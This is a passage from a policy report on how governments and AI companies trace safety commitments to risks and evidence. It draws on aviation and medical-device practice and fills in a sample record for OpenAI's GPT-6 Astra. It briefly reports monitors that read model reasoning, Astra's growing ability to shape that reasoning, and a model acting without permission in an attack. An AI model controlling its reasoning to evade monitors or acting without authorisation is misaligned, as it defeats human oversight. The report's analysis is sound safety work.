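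The White House said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework isn't, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. It still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Nor had it done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

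The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

So the government appears to have met its commitment on time, but outsiders can't trace what it produced or judge whether it is adequate. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a published set of hacking challenges could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. It makes less sense for an unclassified framework that tells companies how to take part.

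Even responsibility for the work is less clear than it appears from the order. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks. Less than a year later, the order gave the director of the NSA the final decision on which models count as covered. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of several bodies the departments must consult. The order doesn't mention the earlier arrangement or explain the change. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's center, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that is almost impossible for outsiders to follow.

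The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, no independent party would catch a mistake. It also notes that the order has no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. It recommends that NIST publish criteria, which would not require declassifying any tests.

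Ordinary regulation would have left a better record. A US agency that changes a binding rule generally has to announce the change, take public comments and give a reasoned basis, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out when analyzing a similar proposal from OpenAI. The June order rules out mandatory licensing and lets companies choose whether to participate, which probably spared the administration most of that process. Companies may find a voluntary system less burdensome, but the public doesn't get the explanation that rulemaking would have required.

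### Tags that connect actions to risks

A government document can link its actions to risks much more precisely. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) describes 12 risks, from CBRN weapons to made-up answers, and suggests more than 200 actions. Each action has a code and a list of the risks it addresses.

For example, NIST suggests that organizations write a test plan before they develop highly capable models, so they can regularly check whether a model could help with CBRN weapons or hacking. NIST tags this action "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security". Readers can use the tags to find the risks linked to an action or all the actions linked to a risk.

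These tags would be especially useful if the government changed its mind about a risk. The US Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the broader risk framework that the profile belongs to. The profile's 12 risks include information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. If NIST made the same deletions in the profile, anyone could use the tags to list the actions that had lost their only stated reason. The Action Plan has no tags, so readers can't do this for its own directives.

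China's framework also links risks and measures, but it starts from the risks. It sorts them into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. It then lists measures under headings that largely follow the same order, so a reader can go from the misuse of weapons knowledge to the advice about training data. This makes it fairly easy to trace a risk to its measures, and a risk with no measure would stand out. The links are less precise than NIST's tags on each action, and many of the measures are broad enough to fit almost any risk.

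Neither document's links include evidence. NIST does cite research when it describes the risks, and it acknowledges that some of the evidence was weak. For example, it noted that the studies available in 2024 had found that chatbots gave little more help with biological weapons than an ordinary search engine. But the test plan is tagged only "CBRN", so a reader can't tell from the tag that NIST was preparing for a future danger rather than responding to a demonstrated one.

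The tags also don't show priority. An action that would halve a risk gets the same tag as one that would barely affect it, so an organization that could carry out only ten of the 200 actions would get little help in choosing them. China's framework goes a little further by including principles for grading how serious a risk is, but it doesn't use the grades to rank its measures. Tags can also make a document look more traceable than it is, because someone could add "CBRN" to every action without checking whether it reduces that risk.

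### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Some of the most important thresholds in AI law are amounts of computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. American rules have used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, which first appeared in a 2023 presidential order and remains in California's SB 53.

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a typical language model takes roughly this many:

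*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model afterward. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

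It was therefore above the European line and below the American one.

The American threshold entered federal policy with *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden's October executive order. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order presented both thresholds as temporary, until the Commerce Department set better ones, and gave no reason for either.

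*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is a likely source of the number. Its authors included people from AI companies and research institutes, and it gave 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold. The order doesn't cite the paper, so the connection is a guess. Even if the guess is right, it traces the number to an example rather than a calculation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number had spread to state bills.

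The EU recorded more of its reasoning. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no computing threshold. Negotiators added one in late 2023, and the final text doesn't record who chose 10^25. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, says that training compute is one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and that the threshold should change as technology does. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would cover the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood such models well enough.

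This probably explains most of the tenfold difference. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold was just below the best model of 2023, so its rules would apply to models that already existed. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's total, so it would apply only to the next generation. Either threshold is sensible, depending on whether a government is more worried about missing a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one. But neither was worked out from a level of harm, as Larkfield's threshold was. The published reasons link computing power to ability, but don't link ability to deaths or damage.

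Critics think even the first step is unreliable. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 operations about 27 months later (3.3 halvings of eight months each), and the American rule would not apply to the new model.

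More recent evidence supports Hooker. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when answering. A threshold that counts only the computing power used in training does not capture gains from the computing power used when answering.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Compute is easy to measure, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler don't think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs.

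That seems the right way to use a compute threshold, and the EU does roughly this. A company can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite being over the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that is under it. The weakness is that someone has to keep checking whether the threshold is still in the right place. Training runs have been getting larger, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and it also misses some efficient ones.

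The June 2026 order tests models for hacking ability instead of measuring compute, which is much closer to the danger. But almost nobody can read the NSA's threshold, so it is harder to challenge than the public compute threshold of 10^26.

### Studies of whole collections of policy documents

Checking commitments one by one is slow, so some researchers have built tools to examine many documents at once. One is AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its editors label each document with the risks it mentions and the strategies it uses. The entry for the White House's 2023 order lists nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies, though a second editor had not yet checked these labels.

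Those labels help people find documents, but they can't show which strategy addresses which risk. Nine risks and 22 strategies make 198 possible pairs, and someone would still have to read the order to find the real ones.

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues introduced the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathered 777 risks from 43 existing lists and sorted them into seven broad domains, such as misinformation, malicious use and the safety of AI systems themselves. The MIT group later used language models to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA by the repository's categories, and found that the documents covered the security of AI systems and failures of governance much more than risks from many AI systems interacting.

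This is forward tracing on a large scale, and it can reveal risks that governments have overlooked. But it measures attention rather than action, so a document that only mentions loss of control in its introduction and one that funds a program to prevent it could both count as covering the risk. A risk may also get little attention because it is small, and the repository records only that somebody listed a risk, not how likely it is.

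Comparisons are even harder because, as Khan notes, the White House's voluntary commitments, the state laws, the EU code and CAISI's testing share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological weapons in a GovAI paper on the risks of publishing the weights of powerful models, and concluded that none was good evidence for the paper's argument. The best was Anthropic's description of tests that outsiders couldn't see. Most of the others led back to one classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to look for dangerous pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show whether the chatbots had made a difference.

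A year later, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research more systematically in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and found that studies were often speculative or limited in their methodological maturity and transparency. Cohere, where some of the team worked, used almost the same words to explain why its framework left out certain risks.

Both checks are valuable but out of date. Later trials had the comparison groups that the classroom exercise lacked, and they found large gains on computer-based biology tasks, though the laboratory results were unclear. The citations were weak in 2023, but the worry behind them was not obviously wrong. Policymakers who read only the citation check might have dismissed a risk that later evidence made more plausible, while those who read only the original paper would have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was.

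### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Researchers disagree about how to handle what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", the choice between regulating too early and waiting too long. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about acting too early. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), they argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, including how much risk AI adds beyond existing technology. They still wanted governments to act in the meantime. They proposed more transparency and research, and a blueprint setting out in advance how policy should respond to possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm.

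Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to this kind of argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They worried that a high standard of proof favors the AI industry, because companies control much of the information that could meet it. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They argued that governments that want evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents.

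Both sides want governments to collect more information now. They disagree mainly about how to respond to a severe risk while the evidence is still poor. Larkfield's rule for adding a safeguard, which compares the chance of danger with the cost of acting, partly answers this. Suppose a reporting rule would cost $10 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if a risk turned out to be real. It is worth having if the chance of that is above 1%. A licensing system that cost $2 billion and prevented $20 billion of harm would need a chance above 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to demand the same evidence for every policy. The cheaper rule may also produce the evidence needed to decide on the more expensive one. Ziosi and colleagues make this argument for California's law in their Carnegie Endowment report.

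Rules can produce evidence about a risk only if there is a way to measure it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would have companies test for loss of control and for progress toward AI that improves itself. Khan objects that nobody has an accepted way to measure either, and that CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it is supposed to assess. The proposal also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. A government could therefore pass such a law and still wait years for evidence about these risks.

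A commitment can be traceable even if the evidence for it is weak. A government could write that it has no good data on a risk, that it is acting because the harm would be enormous, and that it will reconsider after a particular trial. Readers could then see the reasoning, even if they disagreed with it. None of the four documents explains the commitments in the table this way, and none says what finding would lead the government to drop or strengthen a commitment.

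Governments could cite the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at a 2023 summit in Britain as a common evidence base. India's technology minister wrote in the 2026 edition that the report is intended to help shape national strategies. It has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so a strategy could support each commitment by citing a few pages. The British plan came out just before the first full edition, but the three later documents could have used it.

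The report has limits as a foundation for government strategies. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government would still have to explain why its measure suits the risk. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. Its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The published list includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States, and the US government may be less willing to rely on a document it didn't help review.

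The report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, six months before OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. A government that cited the report in September would have needed to check what had changed since February, and including the date in the citation would have helped readers see that they needed to check too.

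## How do other safety-critical fields keep a traceable record?

Engineers, doctors and climate scientists have spent decades working out how to connect decisions to risks and evidence. The table compares four of their systems.

| System | What it links | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Requirements, code and tests | Engineers acting for the aviation regulator | The aircraft's certificate, but not the links |
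| ISO 14971, for medical devices | Hazards, controls, tests and remaining risks | The manufacturer, and often a regulator | Warnings about significant remaining risks |
| IPCC reports, for climate science | Findings, evidence and the degree of agreement | Review Editors and outside reviewers | The whole report |
| GRADE, for medical guidelines | A recommendation, the judgments behind it and their evidence | The guideline panel | Often the completed table |

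### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations. Manufacturers that use it must follow it in all applicable respects.

The standard requires a chain of increasingly detailed requirements, described in Jama Software's *Live Traceability for Airborne Systems Development*. Requirements for the whole system lead to high-level software requirements, which lead to low-level ones, and programmers write the code from those. Both levels of software requirement also link to tests.

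Suppose an autopilot must switch off when the pilot pulls hard on the controls. A high-level requirement might give the software half a second to do this. A low-level one might specify that the software reads a force sensor 20 times a second and switches the autopilot off after three high readings in a row. The links then lead to the code that implements this and the tests that check it.

Engineers can follow the links forward to find required functions that nobody has built, and backward to find code that no requirement called for, as NASA's software handbook explains. A missing link counts against the manufacturer when a Designated Engineering Representative reviews the software, according to Hardware AI Review's *DO-178C Guide*. The FAA authorizes these experts to check compliance, and some of them work for the manufacturer.

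Tracing can show that the software meets its requirements, but a separate safety assessment has to establish that the requirements are safe. Tracing also shows little about how functions affect each other. In Wong's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski warns that testing each function in isolation leaves "a big verification hole" where functions exchange data and control.

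### A medical device, row by row

ISO 14971 starts from hazards and requires manufacturers to keep a risk management file for each medical device or device family. The file covers the analysis of each risk, the controls, the checks on those controls and the remaining risk (Greenlight Guru's *What are the Risk Management Documentation Requirements of ISO 14971?* lists the contents). The standard also requires manufacturers to define their own acceptable level of risk, rather than setting one for them (Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*). AI companies, by contrast, have mostly not stated their risk tolerance.

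Here is how one hazard might look in the file for a pump that delivers painkillers. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A nurse types 50 milliliters an hour instead of 5.0, and the patient gets ten times too much |
| Estimated risk | 100 such errors per million infusions, of which 1 in 20 causes serious injury, so 5 injuries per million; the manufacturer accepts at most 0.5 |
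| Control | A built-in list of maximum rates for each drug |
| Requirement | The pump must not start above the maximum for the selected drug |
| Test | Enter 1,000 excessive rates, covering every drug on the list |
| Result | The pump refuses all 1,000 |
| Remaining risk | Nurses bypass the list in 5% of infusions, so 0.25 injuries per million (5 × 0.05) |

The remaining risk is half the manufacturer's limit, so the pump can go on sale. But that figure depends on how nurses behave as well as on the test. If hospitals report that nurses bypass the list in 15% of infusions, the risk rises to 0.75 injuries per million. That is over the limit, even though the pump would still pass its test. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had a similar problem when they worked normally for the public but didn't run on its contractor platforms.

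ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information about a medical device after release, and about similar devices, and to revisit the risk analysis if an estimate no longer holds, according to MatrixOne's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. Manufacturers must also review the risk management file before release, but the reviewers can be the same people who did the analysis. Regulators may inspect the file, but the public normally can't see it. Patients and doctors mainly learn about the remaining risks from the device's instructions.

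### When the evidence is mixed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can't test the climate directly, so its authors weigh many studies that differ in method and quality. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told them to support each key finding with a "traceable account", a description of the evidence and the degree of agreement behind it.

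Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings, they can assign a level of confidence, or a probability if the evidence allows one. Each word for probability has a fixed meaning, so "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Anthropic's staff survey on automated research couldn't have supported even "unlikely" under these rules, because its most reassuring answer was a chance below 50%.

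Where one finding depends on another, the guidance suggests judging the certainty of each separately. An AI company could separately state how sure it is that a model helps novices in the laboratory and how sure it is that such help would lead to more attacks.

Review Editors help keep the language consistent across chapters. The public can read the result. References in curly brackets link paragraphs in the technical summary to the chapter sections they are based on, as in the 2013 text that GreenFacts reprints.

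GRADE, a method for writing medical guidelines, also covers the step from evidence to decision. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) describes a table with 12 criteria for decisions that affect a whole population, including benefits, harms, cost and fairness. For each criterion, a panel records the evidence separately from its own assumptions, and it should note when it finds no evidence. A government strategy in this form would have had to cite evidence for each risk or note that it had none.

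Their worked example asks whether patients with an irregular heartbeat should switch from warfarin to a newer drug, dabigatran. In a large trial lasting about two years, patients on dabigatran had about 11 fewer strokes per 1,000 than those on warfarin, but possibly four more heart attacks. The panel rated the stroke evidence as only moderately certain, partly because patients on warfarin knew which drug they were taking. Dabigatran would also cost an extra €30 million a year for 66,000 patients.

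The panel suggested switching only for patients whose warfarin treatment wasn't working well even though they took it properly. It called this a weak recommendation because of the cost and the uncertainty about rare, severe side effects. Someone who thinks cost should matter less can see where they disagree with the panel.

Some panels complain that the tables are complex and take extra work. Alonso-Coello and colleagues reply that the judgments themselves are complex. DECIDE's *Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* directs readers to a searchable database of completed tables.

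### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case turns records like these into an argument. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Larkfield's might look like this:

- **Claim:** with its filter, the model adds at most five expected deaths a year.
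- **Argument:** the unfiltered model would add 38, but the filter stops nine in ten attempts and runs on all traffic, which leaves 3.8.
- **Evidence:** the estimates behind the 38 deaths, the filter's test results, and logs that compare the traffic reaching the model with the traffic reaching the filter.

Writing out the argument shows that "runs on all traffic", the assumption that failed at Anthropic, needs evidence of its own.

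British industry adopted safety cases widely after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set goals rather than detailed rules. They became mandatory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The idea is that the operator knows the system best and so should have to show that it is safe.

Among AI companies, Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" most directly. It said in September 2025 that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. It also said it would extend these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. Researchers at Anthropic sketched safety cases for more dangerous future models in 2024, but the company calls its published arguments risk reports.

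It isn't clear how much safety cases help. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research them, say there is little empirical evidence of the benefits.

### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody checked against the aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the year before should have identified this danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

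The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists some of the errors.

| Entry in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation covered the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
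| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Finding these errors required comparing the document with the aircraft, not more cross-referencing. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could easily have done this, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

Other failures were visible in the record itself. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted as Haddon-Cave's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was in both groups. The defense ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because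 it had flown for 30 years.

Even so, Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have the armed forces write them with help from front-line staff instead of outsourcing them to industry.

That advice is harder to apply to AI. An AI company usually both builds and operates its model, so in-house authors know the system well, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it.

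### The 737 MAX: a record that fell behind the design

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, then modified it for low-speed flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

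The review found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS and, as Reuters reported, that the documents never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing also never fully assessed how a mistaken activation would appear to pilots, according to accident investigators cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

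Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concluded that if two planes of a compliant model could crash within five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

One of those regulations, the Changed Product Rule, lets a manufacturer reassess only the changed parts of an approved design and the areas they affect. The technical review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the process did not adequately address how changes add up or interact. It recommended evaluating every change at the level of the whole aircraft. AI companies take a similar shortcut when they rely on an older model's evaluations, as Google initially did when the Midas Project asked about its Deep Think update.

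The public could have learned little of this before the crashes. Even the technical review team had to spend two weeks going through records held by Boeing. DeFazio and Larsen (2020), who led the House investigation, later urged the FAA to reveal the design changes and the data behind any decision to let the plane fly again.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies could adopt much of this without new science. They could link each hazard to a control and a test, give fixed meanings to the words they use for probability, and record which conclusions rest on evidence and which on judgment. But AI differs from these fields in ways that limit how much the companies can borrow.

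AI has very little accident data. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, which is enough flying to show whether safety is improving. With AI catastrophes, a few quiet years prove almost nothing. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, there would be a 5% chance of three years without one:

*(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05*

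Companies therefore have to rely on trials, tests and near misses, which are closer to the mixed evidence that the IPCC and GRADE handle.

Programmers write flight software to meet requirements, so they can trace each part of the code back to one. Nobody can do this for an individual weight in an AI model, because training sets the weights. A company can still trace the tests and safeguards around the model, but the hazards change with each model, so it has to check those tests and safeguards again each time. AI models also change more often than aircraft. OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026, while the 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of a plane first certified in 1967.

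Publishing the evidence can be dangerous. A pump manufacturer can describe a typing error without making the error more likely, but Larkfield would help the people it is trying to stop if it published the exact laboratory steps its model can explain. Parts of an AI record therefore can't be as open as an IPCC report. Aviation is a closer model, because the detailed evidence stays with the manufacturer and the regulator. But the 737 MAX shows that this works only if the regulator gets an up-to-date account of the whole system.

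## What should a traceability standard for AI commitments require?

A traceability standard would specify what companies and governments should record about each safety commitment, so that an outsider could trace it from the risk to the action. Aviation and medicine have had such standards for decades. Several proposals for AI cover parts of this, but none covers a single commitment's history from its origin to its latest revision.

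### A minimum record for one commitment

The record in the table is this report's own synthesis. Each of its ten fields addresses a gap identified in an earlier section. A company would fill in one record per commitment, and most records should fit on a page or two.

| Field | What goes in it | A gap that shows the need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A code that stays with the commitment across versions and documents | OpenAI has matching thresholds in two documents, with no list connecting them |
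| Risk and threat model | The harm, who or what could cause it, and how a model would contribute | The June 2026 US order refers only to "new national security considerations" |
| Evidence, with date and limits | The studies, tests or incidents behind the risk, or the word "none" | None of the eight government commitments cites any |
| Stated inference | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the threshold and the verdict | Anthropic rated a risk "very low" using a survey whose most reassuring answer was "below 50%" |
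| Threshold and test | The line, and the results that would count as crossing it | OpenAI didn't say how many of its four biology tests a model has to pass |
| Required action | What must happen, where it applies, who is responsible, the deadline and the date of completion | Anthropic's biological-weapons filters weren't running on its contractor platforms |
| Verdicts by model | A dated judgment on each model and each major update | Google didn't identify the evaluation that covered its Deep Think update |
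| Revision history | The old wording, the new wording, the reason and any models near the line | Anthropic gave one clause of explanation for its new novel-weapons threshold |
| Redaction markers | A note wherever something is missing, with the kind of information and the reason | Anthropic's section on automated research had no marked redactions but relied on unpublished survey material |
| Lapse conditions | Findings that would make the reasoning out of date | California still uses a computing threshold that efficient models can stay under |

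The identifier field matters because people lose track of versions. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) corrects a research dossier that dated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework five months too late and relied on a Google DeepMind framework two versions out of date.

Outside archives solve only part of this problem. AGORA has an entry for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as a whole, but readers need to follow the individual promises in it. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, gives each version of a company's policy page a number, a timestamp and a digital fingerprint. In August it recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the only difference was a featured article on the web page. Because software can detect a change to a page without showing whether a commitment changed, the company has to state this itself.

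The inference needs its own field because a company can publish decent evidence and a clear verdict without explaining how it got from one to the other. If Anthropic had been required to complete the sentence "Fifteen of 16 staff put the chance below 50%, so the risk is very low because...", someone at the company would probably have noticed the gap in the reasoning before METR did.

Lapse conditions are easiest to write when a company has done the arithmetic. With its filter, Larkfield expects 3.8 deaths a year from 20 attempted attacks, or 0.19 per attempt. It therefore reaches its limit of five at about 26 attempts:

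*5 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 26*

The record could say that the reasoning no longer holds if attempts exceed 26 a year or if the filter stops fewer than 87% of them. An outsider with new crime figures would then know whether they invalidate the reasoning.

The standard has to allow "none" as an entry for evidence, so that a company can label a provisional threshold, such as Anthropic's for autonomous replication, as provisional.

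### What existing proposals already cover

Samadi, an individual researcher, rates public safety documents in eight categories, from the threat model to monitoring after release. Each category gets a score from 0 to 4, and the weighted scores add up to a total out of 100. In a worked example, Samadi gave 61 points to OpenAI's promise to publish its test results. A separate label rates confidence in the evidence, so that readers don't mistake good organization for strong support.

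However, a document can get a high total score even if a link is missing. The threat model is worth 12 of the 100 points, so a document that earned full marks on everything else would score 88 without explaining what harm it was meant to prevent.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, covers one part of the chain in much more detail. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, with examples of excellent reporting. A companion study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the criteria to three developers' reports from spring 2025. STREAM can help outsiders judge the quality of a test, but it isn't designed to record what the company promised to do about the result or how that promise has changed.

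*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that the companies seldom justified their thresholds or explained how test results translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies that used several kinds of evidence often didn't make clear how they combined them. The paper recommends that future standards require these explanations, and that companies specify in advance what actions an assessment can lead to, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development. This advice is for people writing standards, so it doesn't include a form that a company could fill in for each commitment.

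Two older formats could make the records readable by software. The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV in 2013. It describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people responsible, so a program could follow a safeguard back to a test and from there to a study. But PROV records only that one thing came from another, not whether the inference was good. NIST developed OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) for computer security. An OSCAL file can list security controls, the results of checking them, and a plan with deadlines for fixing what failed. Observations in the file can also have expiry dates.

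| Proposal | Fields it covers best | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Samadi's audit | Threat model, evidence, threshold, redactions | Permanent identifier, deadlines |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Evidence and tests, for chemical and biological abilities | Required action, revision history |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Risk, inference, threshold, responsibility | Permanent identifier, a separate record for each commitment |
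| PROV | Identifier, origins, revisions | Inference, threshold, lapse conditions |
| OSCAL | Identifier, action with owner and deadline | Threat models for AI, inference |

A standard could therefore borrow most of its parts. STREAM could supply the detail for biological tests, and OSCAL the file format. Documenting the inference would take the most new work, because companies would have to write down judgments they now mostly keep to themselves.

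### The record filled in for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is a good commitment to try this on because the company has acted on it and published a lot about what it did. In the table, "public" means outsiders can fill in the field, "partial" means they can fill in some of it, and "blank" means they can find nothing specific enough to check. The entries refer to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied when it released Astra.

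| Field | What outsiders can find | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A version, category and level, but no code; the same threshold is called Tier 3 in another document | Partial |
| Risk and threat model | Two routes to harm and three catastrophic scenarios | Public |
| Evidence, with date and limits | The Hugging Face attack, for models acting without permission; no study or estimate for misuse by people | Partial |
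| Stated inference | The conclusions, with some of the reasoning | Partial |
| Threshold and test | The exact threshold, but no result that would count as "many" systems | Partial |
| Required action | A rule to halt development until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard, but no date on which it did so | Partial |
| Verdicts by model | Astra: Critical not ruled out in August, Critical in September; GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: High | Public |
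| Revision history | Change logs, but OpenAI published its reading of one cyber rule only in a system card | Partial |
| Redaction markers | General statements of what OpenAI withheld and why, but no marker at each gap | Partial |
| Lapse conditions | Nothing specific to this verdict | Blank |

Even the fields marked "public" could be better. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes two routes to harm, misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model. It gives as scenarios a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The last might fall short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold for economic damage, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

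The blank field would be fairly easy to fill. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it updates a model's report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, such as further training or a serious incident. These triggers are too general for an outsider to know when the case for Astra would fail.

OpenAI came closer to a lapse condition in the system card's discussion of monitoring. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so it matters whether a model can control what it writes there. In tests that compared reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the card doesn't specify the limit. Defining the limit as a score on a test like this one would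 turn that statement into a lapse condition.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The gap in the required-action field is more serious because it makes OpenAI's promise hard to check. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's rule requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published that rule in 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

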